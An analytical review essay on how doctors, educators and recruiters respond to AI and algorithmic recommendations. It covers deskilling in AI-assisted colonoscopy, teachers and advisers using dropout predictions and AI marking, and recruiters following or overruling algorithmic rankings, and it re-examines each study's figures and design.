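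In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Zhou (2025) considers such differences between patients to be the study's main problem, and adds that the paper doesn't explain in detail how patients were selected. The figures for the individual centres support her concern. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published counts.

| Centre | Before introduction | After introduction, software off | Change in points |
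|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 of 197 (29.4%) | 33 of 157 (21.0%) | −8.4 |
| 2 | 43 of 198 (21.7%) | 23 of 110 (20.9%) | −0.8 |
| 3 | 79 of 199 (39.7%) | 53 of 192 (27.6%) | −12.1 |
| 4 | 46 of 201 (22.9%) | 36 of 189 (19.0%) | −3.8 |

The four centres contributed 197, 198, 199 and 201 examinations from the first period. These numbers are surprisingly similar for counts of every eligible examination over roughly three months. Each centre may instead have supplied about 200 records. If so, it matters how the centres chose them, and part of the apparent rise in the number of examinations would be an artefact.

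The two centres with the highest detection rates at the start also had the largest falls. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the other two had less room to fall, but they acknowledge that the pattern could be regression to the mean. A centre that has an unusually good autumn will probably have a more ordinary winter, with or without AI. Without Centre 3, the overall fall would be 4.5 points and could be due to chance. The pattern is similar among the doctors. The five women started at 37.5% and the fourteen men at 25.2%, and both groups ended at 22.4%.

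Zhou also points out that the study did not record how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel. Doctors find less when they hurry, so without these times nobody can tell whether the doctors inspected more quickly in the second period or looked less carefully for the same length of time.

### Lost skill or less effort

Even if exposure to the software caused the whole fall, "deskilling" may be the wrong word for it. Budzyń and colleagues argue that ordinary changes in skill can't explain their result, because doctors this experienced are unlikely to change much in a few months. That is also a reason to doubt that the doctors forgot how to recognise an adenoma in that time.

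It is easier to believe that the doctors paid less attention. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to such support become less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when detection software was running, and another in which people reading mammograms found fewer cancers when they expected help from a computer. Neither experiment followed anyone over months of use, but both make it plausible that doctors who get used to looking less widely could keep doing so when the software is off.

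A doctor who has lost a skill needs practice, while one who has stopped concentrating might only need a reminder that the software is off. A lapse of attention could also disappear within days of removing the software, but rebuilding a skill would take longer.

It is also uncertain whether patients were harmed. The doctors found 0.062 advanced adenomas, the type most likely to become cancer, per examination before and 0.063 after. They found cancer in six patients before and eight after. There is no sign that they missed more of these dangerous growths, but the numbers are too small to rule it out.

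### Three years in Japan

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed doctors at one Japanese centre for much longer, from January 2021 to December 2023. The centre installed detection software in half of its examination rooms and divided patients equally between the rooms. The researchers matched patients with similar characteristics, which left 2,356 examined with the software and 2,356 without it.

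The researchers tracked performance with a running total that rises when a doctor does better than a target and falls when she does worse, so a lasting change in performance changes the slope. They did this separately for a stronger group of doctors, who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the software arrived, and a weaker group, who had found them in fewer. With the software, both groups improved. Without it, the stronger group improved and the weaker group stayed about the same.

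The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025) called the Japanese study the first robust evidence that long use does not deskill doctors. It contrasted this with the Polish study, which it wrongly described as finding a decline after AI was withdrawn, especially among less experienced doctors. The Polish doctors were all experienced, and they were still using the software on other days. The editorial acknowledged that the Japanese study covered only one centre and that the research team included developers of the software.

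Regression to the mean does not explain the improvement among the stronger doctors, because it would have lowered their detection rates. But it would have raised the weaker doctors' rates, so an unchanged rate in that group could hide a small loss. A more general problem is that every doctor worked both with and without the software, and doctors may improve over three years whatever equipment they use. If practice raised unaided detection by 5 points and exposure to AI lowered it by 3, the researchers would see a rise of 2 points and miss the deskilling.

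Researchers also dispute whether the patients in the two kinds of room were alike. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, noted that doctors without the software had found more large adenomas and more than twice the rate of invasive cancer. They suggest that the software may distract doctors by drawing their attention to trivial growths. Okumura's team, in *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), reported 79 high-grade adenomas and 31 cancers without the software, and 72 and 16 with it.

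The percentages in the dispute make the gap look larger than the counts do. The reply gives the cancer rate without the software as 1.8%, but 31 cancers in 2,356 patients is 1.3%. The published percentages fit the counts only if they are shares of the growths doctors found, not of patients. Because the software helps doctors find many small growths, it lowers the share that are dangerous even if the number of dangerous ones stays the same. In counts, the difference in high-grade adenomas nearly disappears, but the group without the software still had almost twice as many cancers.

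Okumura's team replied that these cancers averaged about 2 cm across and were easy to see without help, so the patients probably differed in ways that the matching had missed. This is a reasonable defence of the software, but it weakens the evidence against deskilling. If patients in the rooms without software had more disease, changes over the years in which patients were sent to which room could hide a decline in the doctors' unaided performance. The team also agreed that the software's direct effect is hard to separate from what doctors learned by using it.

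### Taking the software away in Norway

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, compared 5,013 colonoscopies that 13 Norwegian doctors performed before they had used the software, while they used it and after it was removed altogether. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. Seven of the doctors had performed between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies before the study, and the other six had performed more. The table shows the share of examinations in which the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or larger. The researchers used this measure instead of the adenoma detection rate because it doesn't require laboratory results.

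| Doctors | Before | With the software | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| All (13) | 29.7% | 31.5% | 30.0% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the software, but the experienced doctors did not. After the software was removed, neither group's results differed significantly from its results at the start. The less experienced doctors seem to have kept more than half of their gain, but two of the seven performed half of the examinations in the last series, and both had been good at finding polyps from the start. When the researchers compared each doctor with their own earlier results, the remaining gain almost disappeared (odds ratio 1.03).

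A moderate loss of skill among experienced doctors is compatible with both this result and the Polish one, though the two appear to conflict. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review, calls the studies of deskilling inconsistent, but the confidence intervals overlap. For experienced doctors in Norway, the odds ratio after the tool was removed was 0.93 (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish odds ratio was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89). The lower end of the Norwegian interval would mean a fall from 28% to 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland.

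Pedersen and colleagues offer another way to reconcile the Polish and Norwegian results. The Polish doctors still used the software on some days and worked without it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Exposure might cause a temporary loss that fades once the software is gone, which would fit a lapse of attention better than a lost skill. The Norwegian averages can't confirm this, because they cover the whole series after removal, and a dip in the first few weeks might not show. The researchers could look for one by sorting those examinations by the time since each doctor last used the software.

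The experienced Norwegian doctors may also have been a poor test of deskilling because they got little from the software. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some of them may have been reluctant to use it effectively, and some doctors found its sound signal disturbing. Doctors who ignore a tool are unlikely to become dependent on it. The less experienced doctors did respond to the software, but they were also gaining experience. About 17 months passed on average between their first and last series, so normal improvement could have hidden a loss of skill.

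Doctors who learn colonoscopy with AI from the beginning are a separate case, because they have no earlier skill to lose. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared doctors trained with detection software to doctors trained conventionally. In their later independent work, those trained with the software had an adenoma detection rate 5.3 percentage points higher and spent 0.8 minutes longer on the inspection. If they worked without the software by then, this suggests that training with it taught them to look more carefully. But the study included only six doctors, so one or two naturally thorough people in one group could produce the same difference, even with 6,000 patients examined.

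### What follows for trials

Raji and Liu's formulas hold doctors' unaided decisions fixed. If those decisions do change, trials that compare cases with and without the tool can misestimate its effect, even when doctors' assisted decisions stay the same.

In the Polish study, for example, the centres switched the software on and off by date. A trial that compared only these days would show that the software raised detection by 2.9 points, from 22.4% to 25.3%. Yet detection with the software was 3.1 points lower than before it arrived. If exposure to the software caused the entire 6.0-point fall on days without it, the software made detection worse on both kinds of day, but the trial would still show a benefit. In general, a trial of this kind measures the tool's global effect minus its skilling effect, which here is −3.1 − (−6.0) = 2.9. If doctors instead learn from the tool, the trial makes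 it look less useful than it is.

Budzyń and colleagues suspect that this explains part of the benefit in earlier randomised trials of colonoscopy software. Zhou replies that one would have to check whether the comparison group's doctors in each trial had been using AI. A large American trial avoids the problem because it randomised whole hospitals. In *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026), 42 randomly selected facilities for military veterans received detection software and 97 others did not. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the facilities with the software and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others.

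The difference between these changes is 4.9 points. Doctors at the comparison facilities did not get the software, so it can't have made them worse, and at least this much of the benefit is unlikely to come from deskilling. The difference is smaller than the 8 points in earlier trials, as one would expect if deskilling had inflated those results. But it may also be smaller because detection was already high in these facilities, or because the doctors did not have to use the software. About three-quarters of the 124 doctors who answered a survey said they used it in more than 80% of screening and surveillance examinations, according to *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* in GI & Hepatology News.

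A quarter of the surveyed doctors worried about relying on the software too much. The trial did not establish whether doctors who had it became worse without it, because the records don't show which examinations they used it in. To find out, the facilities could have switched it off on randomly chosen days and compared those examinations with examinations at facilities that had never had it. This comparison is becoming harder to make, because the veterans' health service will soon have few doctors who have never used the software. It decided, based on the trial's results, to buy it for all its facilities.

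Changes in unaided decisions also distort the switch rate. A doctor who has learned the tool's patterns can seem less responsive to it than before, and one who has become careless without the tool can seem more responsive. If the careless doctor's agreement with the tool falls from 80% to 70% when its recommendation is hidden but stays at 90% when it is shown, her switch rate rises from 0.5 to 0.67, even though her assisted decisions haven't changed.

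Wang and Baiocchi's staggered design would reveal such changes, because some of its groups stop using the tool. Researchers would have to follow those groups for some months afterwards to distinguish a lapse of attention from a lost skill. They would also need about 820 examinations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall as large as the one in Poland, and about 3,400 for a fall half as large. They would need more still to allow for differences between doctors.

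## Do teachers, schools and colleges act on algorithmic predictions?

Teachers and teaching assistants change some of their marks and comments when they see suggestions from software. Researchers know much less about how staff respond to predictions of which students will drop out, because most evaluations record student outcomes rather than staff decisions. None of the studies in this section deliberately varied how much experience the decision makers had with the tool.

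### From a flag to a graduation

Many schools and colleges use software that flags students who seem likely to drop out, and a counsellor or adviser then decides whom to help. A flag can raise the graduation rate only if the counsellor helps a student she would otherwise have left alone and the help works. The overall effect is therefore a product:

effect on graduation = share of students flagged × extra share of them who get help × effect of the help

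Suppose the software flags 20% of students, staff act on 30% of the flags because of the tool, and acting raises a student's chance of graduating by 5 percentage points. The graduation rate then rises by 0.2 × 0.3 × 5 = 0.3 points. If 90% of students would graduate anyway, a trial would need more than 150,000 students in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this rise, and more still if it randomised whole schools. Among flagged students the rise is 1.5 points, and if 70% of them would graduate anyway, a trial would still need about 14,000 of them in each group.

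The change in the counsellors' decisions would be far easier to detect. If they help 40% of flagged students when they can't see the flags and 70% when they can, the switch rate is 0.5. A trial could detect that difference with about 40 flagged students in each group, or somewhat more if a few counsellors made all the decisions.

A trial may find no effect on graduation because counsellors ignore the flags, or because they follow them but offer help that doesn't work. It may also find no effect when counsellors follow the flags and the help works. A counsellor who has time for only 50 students a year can help more flagged students only by helping fewer of the others. If the help raises each student's chance of graduating by 5 percentage points, the expected number of graduates stays the same.

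### Wisconsin's early warning system

Wisconsin introduced its Dropout Early Warning System in 2012. Every year the system estimates the probability that each public school student in grades 5 to 8 will finish high school on time, using more than 40 characteristics such as test scores, family income and school size. It labels each student low, moderate or high risk. High school counsellors mainly use the predictions to decide which new students need attention first. The state recommends that they start with the high-risk group, about 11% of students, but doesn't require it.

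Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, compared the predictions with the records of about 215,000 students. Nearly 97% of students labeled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labeled moderate-risk and fewer than 70% of those labeled high-risk. The labels distinguished well between groups, but these graduation rates don't show whether anyone acted on them.

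The researchers compared students just either side of each cut-off because the labels had not been randomly assigned. For most students, the high-risk label applies when the predicted probability of graduating is below about 75.5%. Students close to that figure are nearly alike, so a difference in graduation rates between those above and below it probably comes from the label. The high-risk label raised the graduation rate by an estimated 4.8 percentage points compared with the moderate-risk label, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −2.0 to 11.6. The estimated increase from the moderate-risk label, compared with the low-risk label, was 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1).

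These estimates provide little evidence about how counsellors responded. With 1,888 students, the comparison at the high-risk cut-off had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect was nearly 10 points. If help raises a student's chance of graduating by 5 points, the label can't raise the graduation rate by more than 5 points, even if counsellors help every labelled student and no others. If the label leads counsellors to help an extra 30% of students, the effect is 1.5 points. The estimate of 4.8 points is therefore probably too high, unless help raises the chance of graduating by much more than 5 points.

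The comparison also measures only the response to the label. Schools can see the predicted probability too, and a counsellor who ranks students by it would treat those just above and just below the cut-off almost identically. The comparison would then show no effect, even if her decisions depended entirely on the software.

The study's only data on staff behaviour are log-ins to the website that displays the predictions. About two-thirds of school districts logged in at least once a year. The data don't show which students the counsellors then helped. Perdomo and colleagues suggest that schools may lack the guidance and resources to give effective help to students labelled high-risk.

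They also doubt that individual predictions are necessary. They built a second model that used only characteristics of the school and district, such as average test scores and local income. Of the 11% of students this model ranked as most at risk, 68% graduated, compared with 61% for a model that also used individual characteristics. If help raised the graduation rate by 5 percentage points in both groups, it would produce the same number of extra graduates in each.

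This is an argument about how a state should divide its money between schools. A counsellor can't use the second model to choose which students to see, because it gives nearly the same score to students in the same school and year. But Perdomo and colleagues found that, within a given school environment, characteristics such as test scores were only weakly related to graduation, which suggests that the individual predictions are less informative for her than their statewide accuracy implies. A counsellor who already knows her students may have good reason to ignore some of the labels.

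### Trials in high schools and universities

The US Department of Education tested an early warning system in a randomised trial, which Faria and colleagues reported in 2017. According to Perdomo and colleagues, the trial covered 73 schools with roughly 38,000 students in three Midwestern states, and about half of the schools were assigned to introduce the system. After a year, slightly fewer students in those schools were chronically absent, but the system had no effect on suspensions or the share of students with low grade averages. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) adds that fewer students failed courses. Both accounts may be right, because a student can pass a course she would otherwise have failed and still have a low average.

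Absence can change within months, so it is easier to study than graduation. Because the trial randomised schools, the fall in absence suggests that some staff did something differently. But the system included intervention and monitoring as well as predictions, and staff who start to watch attendance closely may improve it without acting on any particular flag. The schools also struggled to put the system into practice, so the effects may have been small partly because nobody used some of the flags. Mac Iver and colleagues ran a similar trial in 41 schools over two years and reached much the same conclusions.

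Dawson, Jovanović and colleagues (2017), in *From prediction to impact*, evaluated a university pilot programme that ran from 2012 to 2014. A model flagged 1,868 of 11,160 students, and the university provided learning support and remedial help. The researchers found a link between this support and slightly better retention when they used common statistical methods, but not when they used mixed-effects models, which allow for differences between individual students.

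Raji and Liu cite this study as a randomised trial, but its abstract mentions no random assignment. Without it, the students who received support may have differed from the others from the start. The later analysis's finding of no effect is also uncertain, because its mixed-effects models explained over 99% of the variation, and models flexible enough to do that may leave little for the support to explain. Either way, the evaluation measured whether students stayed at the university, not whether the flags changed what staff did.

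Raji and Liu also cite a trial by Borrella and colleagues (2019) in a massive open online course. Such courses can automatically message every flagged student. If they do, no human decides whom to contact, so there is no decision maker whose response to the predictions can be measured.

TASO's *new report using learning analytics to prompt student support interventions* describes two British trials, at Nottingham Trent University and Sheffield Hallam University. Each university randomly divided its flagged students into two groups, so staff did not decide how to respond to each flag. One group received an email about the available support, and the other received the same email followed by a phone call from an adviser. Neither university found a measurable difference between the groups in their later engagement with their studies.

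These trials tested part of the last step, the effect of the help. Every flagged student received at least an email, so the results don't show whether the flags were useful. They do suggest that having advisers phone every flagged student might achieve little more than sending an automatic email.

More ambitious help may achieve more. Liu and colleagues cite a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University in which MAAPS, an advising programme that used student data, raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points. The trial tested the whole programme, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from advisers' use of the data and how much from the advising itself.

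### Teaching assistants who see an AI's judgments

When software helps with marking, researchers can observe the educator's decision directly, but agreement with the software is again weak evidence that the educator followed it. In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026), the total marks that the AI and a human gave to handwritten university exams had a correlation of 0.97, although the AI's were 0.68 marks higher on average. A lecturer who ignored the AI would therefore still give similar marks in most cases. Whether she follows it matters most for students near a grade boundary, where two-thirds of a mark can change the grade.

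Lu, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions*, tested marking software in an introductory economics course with 354 students and 11 teaching assistants. The marking guide listed points that each essay should contain, such as that both consumers and producers bear the burden of a tax. For a random half of the students, the software labelled each point as present or missing and drafted a comment for the teaching assistant, who could reverse the label and use, edit or ignore the comment. The two groups swapped for the second essay.

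The assistants' final judgments matched the software's 88.7% of the time. As a rough baseline, an expert who judged 2,100 points in 60 essays by hand agreed with the software on 84.6% of them. If the assistants would have agreed with the software as often as the expert did without its help, their switch rate was (88.7 − 84.6) / (100 − 84.6) = 0.27.

That figure could easily be wrong, because it depends heavily on the assumed baseline. The expert spent more than 13 hours on the task, while the assistants' unaided marks varied a great deal between assistants. The switch rate was 0.55 if the assistants would have agreed with the software on 75% of points unaided, and zero if they would have agreed on 88.7%.

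Comparing the two groups of essays gives better evidence that the assistants responded to the software. With it, their comments averaged 286 words per essay, compared with 157 without it, and their marks varied less from one assistant to another. The software's true influence may have been larger, because the trial randomised students. Each assistant therefore presumably marked both kinds of essay, and could have reused the software's ideas in essays where its suggestions were hidden.

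Whether students benefited is less certain. After statistical adjustment, students whose assistants had used the software scored 5 percentage points higher on their revised essays. But the same AI procedure generated the suggestions and scored the essays, so students may have learned to satisfy the marking guide as the software applied it. People marked a later test without knowing which group each student was in, and the two groups' scores did not differ significantly.

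Suggestions can also make teachers' decisions more accurate. In *Improving Medical Assessment Validity with Generative AI*, teachers classified exam questions by the type of thinking they required. The AI model's suggestions were right 95% of the time, and teachers who had them agreed with an expert more often.

### Wrong marks from a colleague or an AI

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked 1,339 Greek teachers to check a mark that was deliberately wrong. Each teacher saw one student's exercise with five answers, already labelled as correct or incorrect, and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. The fair mark was 8 for some teachers, who saw four correct answers, and 2 for the others, who saw only one. The researchers also randomised whether they attributed the suggestion to a colleague or to an AI. The table shows how far the teachers'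 own marks were from the fair mark on average.

| Fair mark | Suggested mark | Error if from a colleague | Error if from an AI | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 | 1.38 | 1.58 | 0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| 2 | 5 | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

When the suggested mark was too low, teachers corrected it less if they thought it came from an AI rather than a colleague. Goulas et al. report that the remaining error was 22% larger, a figure they get by dividing the adjusted difference by the unadjusted average error for a colleague's marks. The two unadjusted averages differ by 14%. When the suggested mark was too high, its source made no significant difference, but that estimate is too imprecise on its own to rule out an effect as large as the one for low marks. When the researchers analysed all the teachers together, the effect of the source did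 differ significantly between marks that were too low and marks that were too high.

This experiment doesn't give a switch rate because every teacher saw a suggestion. If all the teachers would otherwise have given the fair mark of 8, and all their errors were in the direction of the suggestion, those who saw the AI's mark moved about 53% of the way towards it, and those who saw a colleague's mark moved 46% of the way. But some might have given a different mark even without a suggestion. In their written comments, teachers said marks should take account of illness, learning difficulties and family circumstances. A teacher reluctant to give any student a 2 would look as if she had followed the suggestion of 5.

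It is also unclear why teachers responded differently to the AI and the colleague. Goulas et al. argue that teachers accepted the low mark because a strict AI seemed competent. But they also report that teachers rated the colleague as more able than the AI, whether the mark was too low or too high. Teachers gave these ratings after choosing their own marks, so they may have been partly justifying a decision they had already made.

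In ordinary marking, teachers would have to find the mistakes themselves before correcting the mark. That might lead them to rely on the AI more, or to look at the work more carefully because nobody has checked the answers for them.

The same researchers have since registered an experiment that could measure responsiveness, *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2025). They planned to recruit about 1,500 teachers, each of whom would mark several short pieces of work. For each piece, a teacher would see no suggestion, an AI's suggested mark, or a suggested mark with an explanation. Some suggestions would be accurate and others inaccurate, so the researchers could calculate a separate switch rate for each kind. Another registered trial, *Teacher Biases and AI*, was designed to test whether access to a chatbot changes teachers' biases when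 they mark real student work.

### Forecasting grades and reading applications

Teachers also judge how well a student is likely to do. Wang, Ni and colleagues, in *Shaping Human-AI Collaboration in Education*, asked 59 trainee teachers to predict students' final grades from eight facts, such as earlier grades, absences and weekly study time. Each participant made 25 predictions. One group saw an AI's prediction before giving their own. The other group predicted first, then saw the AI's prediction and could revise their own.

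The two groups were about equally accurate, but they could still have relied on the AI to different degrees, because relying on it more would improve some predictions and worsen others. In the group that predicted first, a better measure of reliance is the fraction of the distance each participant moved from their first prediction to the AI's.

Participants made smaller errors and trusted the AI more when their prediction matched the AI's. But some students are easier to predict, and for them both the participant and the AI tend to be right and therefore to agree. We therefore can't conclude that agreement made participants more accurate.

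Admissions officers sometimes receive data without a recommendation. Bastedo and colleagues (2022) studied officers who saw information about applicants' schools, which can help an officer judge whether a student did well with the opportunities available. Researchers can test whether this information changes who gets in, but they can't calculate an agreement rate or a switch rate without a recommendation to compare with the officer's decision. Evidence that officers use the information therefore doesn't show that they would follow an algorithm that recommended whom to admit.

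### Experience with the tools

Some of these studies offer limited evidence on how educators respond as they get used to a tool. In Wisconsin, the share of districts that logged in each year showed no clear trend between 2018 and 2021, apart from a drop at the start of the pandemic, so districts didn't lose interest in the predictions over that period. But one log-in is enough to download every student's score, so the figures don't show whether counsellors continued to act on them. The system was also already six years old in 2018, and the records would miss any earlier decline.

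In the economics course, the software's apparent effect on the number of comments grew. Assistants wrote 60% more comments with the software than without it on the first essay (10.5 versus 6.6) and twice as many on the second (15.1 versus 7.5). They may have relied on the software more as they became familiar with it. But the two essays had different topics and marking guides, so the software may have produced more suggestions for the second. A staggered start would have helped to separate these explanations.

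The trainee teachers' predictions would allow a different test. The trainees saw the AI's prediction for every student and never learned the real grades, so Raji and Liu's exposure and trust formulas both imply constant responsiveness after the first case. If trainees who made their own predictions before seeing the AI's moved further towards the AI's predictions at the end of the session than near the beginning, a habit that grows with the number of recommendations could explain the change, but neither formula could.

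In Greece, the AI label had a larger effect on low marks among teachers who considered themselves good with technology. This is weak evidence about exposure to AI, because these teachers may have used AI more but may also differ from other teachers in many other ways. The researchers also advise caution about differences between groups of teachers.

University support teams could provide much better evidence. *Stabilising Learner Trajectories* (2025) describes a team that receives a daily estimate of every student's chance of success and uses it as one of the main inputs in deciding whom to contact. A university with such a system could randomise when each adviser starts to see the estimates, hide them for a few randomly selected students, and record whom each adviser contacts.

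## Do recruiters and hiring managers follow algorithmic rankings?

Recruiters follow some algorithmic recommendations but overrule many. In one experiment, professional recruiters adopted fewer than half of the recommendations that contradicted their own judgment, even though they knew the AI was almost always right. It is harder to say whether experience with a tool changes this, because employers learn how well applicants work only after hiring them, and often months later.

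### Managers who overrule a job test

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced an online test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. An algorithm used each applicant's answers to rate them green (high potential, 48% of applicants), yellow (moderate, 32%) or red (the lowest rating, 20%). The firms encouraged their human resources managers to consider the colours but let them hire whomever they preferred. With the test in place, 445 managers hired about 91,000 people.

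Hoffman and colleagues judged the quality of hires mainly by how long they stayed. Turnover was expensive for these firms because new workers spent their first weeks in paid training and the median worker left after 99 days. Locations introduced the test at different times, so the researchers could compare locations that had it with those still hiring without it. Workers hired with the test stayed about 25% longer, or about 14% longer when the researchers counted only those who had already left.

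If the test caused this 25% increase, at least some managers must have hired different people because of it. But the increase is surprisingly large. Among hired workers, greens stayed 11% longer than yellows, who stayed 20% longer than reds. With those gaps, even managers who switched from ignoring color to hiring only greens would have raised the average stay by just 9%. The gaps may be larger among all applicants, because managers presumably hired the reds who impressed them in other ways. The estimate is also imprecise, with a confidence interval that includes 12%.

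To measure how often managers overruled the test, the researchers counted "exceptions". For each person hired, they counted the applicants with a better colour whom the manager had passed over, then divided the total by the highest number possible in that pool to get an exception rate. If a manager fills 5 jobs from 10 greens, 6 yellows and 4 reds, the worst possible choice, all 4 reds and 1 yellow, produces 70 exceptions. If she hires 4 greens and 1 yellow, she has passed over 6 greens for the yellow, so her exception rate is 6/70, or 9%. If she hires 3 greens and 2 reds, the rate is 26/70, or 37%.

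The average exception rate was 22%. Choosing at random from a pool with the average mix of colours, and hiring the average share of applicants, would give a rate of about 32%. Managers therefore favoured applicants with better colours, but they might have done so without the test if those applicants also interviewed well. Applicants had no colours before the test was introduced, and managers could see all the colours afterwards, so the study has no baseline for a switch rate.

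### Private information or bias

A manager may have a good reason to overrule the test, since an interview can reveal things that a questionnaire misses. She may also overrule it because she prefers people like herself or trusts her first impressions too much. Hoffman and colleagues built a model to distinguish these explanations. In the model, an applicant has a value *a* to the firm and other qualities *b* that appeal to the manager but don't help the firm. The manager's payoff from hiring the applicant is:

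(1 − *k*) × *a* + *k* × *b*

The weight *k* measures her bias or error. It is 0 if only the applicant's value to the firm influences her and 1 if only the irrelevant qualities do. She sees the applicant's colour and *b*, and forms a private impression of *a*, which may be more or less accurate.

In this model, managers make more exceptions if they have accurate impressions of applicants, which leads to better hires, or if they have a high *k*, which leads to worse ones. If managers differed only in how much they knew about applicants, those who made the most exceptions would have the best hires.

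The researchers found the opposite when they compared managers at the same location who faced similar applicant pools. Workers stayed about 6% less time when their manager's exception rate was one standard deviation (about 10 percentage points) higher. In the firms that recorded output per hour, the researchers found no sign that managers who made more exceptions hired more productive workers, so these managers did not seem to be trading longer service for faster work.

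The study's main weakness is that its data include hires but not job offers. If every green applicant turns down an offer and the manager then hires a yellow applicant, she appears to have overruled the test. The result held when the researchers used only pools with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this should happen less often.

They also compared workers hired as exceptions with better-scoring applicants from the same pool whom the manager hired in a later month. Greens who had been passed over for a red stayed 14% longer than the red, and yellows passed over for a red stayed 12% longer. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed 4% longer, which could be due to chance. These comparisons probably make the test look better than it is, because the applicants the manager eventually hired may have been stronger than the greens she never hired.

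The model gives each manager a fixed *k* and a fixed accuracy of judgment, and the researchers averaged each manager's exception rate over all the months in the data. Raji and Liu cite the study as an example of treating the tendency to overrule as a fixed personal trait. If that tendency changes with experience, the averages could mislead. New managers might make many exceptions and hire badly, then make fewer exceptions and hire better as they learn the job. The researchers would then find that managers with higher exception rates hired people who left sooner, even if no manager were permanently biased.

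### Recommending candidates to new employers

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by randomising who receives recommendations. Horton (2017), in *The effects of algorithmic labor market recommendations*, did so on oDesk, a website where firms hired freelancers for remote work. *Computer-Mediated Matchmaking* (Horton, 2012), an earlier version of the study, gives the details. The experiment covered 11,414 vacancies from first-time employers. For a random half, the site showed the employer about six suitable freelancers as soon as the vacancy was posted, and the employer could invite them to apply. More than half of the site's employers called themselves start-ups, so probably few of the participants were professional recruiters.

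Of the employers in the group with recommendations, 17.2% invited someone within an hour, compared with 13.2% of the others. If we treat the recommendation as "invite someone now", the switch rate is (17.2 − 13.2) / (100 − 13.2) = 0.05. About one in twenty employers who would not otherwise have invited someone within an hour did so because of the recommendations. This figure leaves out employers who would have invited someone anyway but switched to a recommended freelancer.

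The recommendations nonetheless seem to have increased hiring for technical jobs such as programming. Employers who received recommendations filled 24.6% of these vacancies, compared with 21.1% for employers who did not, an increase of 17% (20% in the published version). The recommendations did not help with other jobs.

Most of the extra technical hires had applied without an invitation. Horton suggests that employers who invited candidates then examined all their applicants more carefully. If so, recommending one candidate can change the decision about another, and counting only the recommended candidates who were hired would miss this effect.

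The increase is also suspiciously large for the number of employers who responded. Horton estimates that about 65% of the employers whom the window prompted to invite someone made a hire they would not otherwise have made. The margin of error gives a range of about 22% to over 100%, so the true figure may be much lower.

### Recruiters with better and worse AI

For an experiment on the quality of recommendations in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters through a freelance platform. Each had at least a year's experience and received their usual hourly rate, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. They reviewed 44 job applications and decided which applicants were good enough at mathematics to interview. Dell'Acqua built the applications from an international survey that tested adults' skills, so the right answers were known.

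One group worked without AI. The others saw recommendations that were about 75% accurate, about 85% accurate or perfect, and their instructions described this accuracy. The recruiters practiced on 12 applications, with feedback after each decision, and then judged 32 more without feedback. The table adds each AI's estimated effect to the average for the group without AI.

| AI | Decisions that matched its recommendation | Correct decisions | Seconds per application |
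|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 72.3% | 20.2 |
| 75% accurate | 53.1% | 75.4% | 30.2 |
| 85% accurate | 73.9% | 74.4% | 18.8 |
| Perfect | 84.9% | 84.8% | 18.8 |

Matching the perfect AI's recommendation is the same as being right, so we can calculate a switch rate, the share of cases where recruiters dropped a differing answer for the AI's. Recruiters with this AI matched it 84.8% of the time, and without AI they would have matched it 72.3% of the time. The switch rate is therefore (84.8 − 72.3) / (100 − 72.3) = 0.45, with a margin of error of about 0.13 either way. Recruiters kept their own answer in more than half of the cases where it differed, even though they stood to earn more by copying every recommendation and their instructions said that the AI was right more than 99% of the time.

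The 53% agreement rate for the least accurate AI is puzzlingly low. If the recruiters and the AI were each right about 75% of the time and made unrelated mistakes, they would agree in about 63% of cases. At those accuracy rates, 53% agreement would require recruiters to be right in about 95% of the cases where the AI was wrong, but in only 69% of those where it was right. The AI's mistakes may have been easy to spot, or the measure of following the AI may not be a simple count of matching decisions.

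Dell'Acqua's main conclusion is that better AI can lead to worse decisions, because people stop making an effort. In the paper's model, a recruiter can either trust the AI or investigate, which takes effort but always reveals the truth. Suppose she thinks investigating is worth the effort only if it raises her chance of being right by more than 10 percentage points. If the AI's signal leaves her 85% sure, she investigates and gets the answer right. If a better AI leaves her 92% sure, she accepts its answer and is wrong 8% of the time.

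The evidence for this conclusion is mixed. Recruiters with the 75% accurate AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% accurate AI. But they spent 10 seconds longer than recruiters with no AI, which the model does not predict, and they did not open significantly more of the applicants' information. They made correct decisions only 1 percentage point more often than recruiters with the better AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52).

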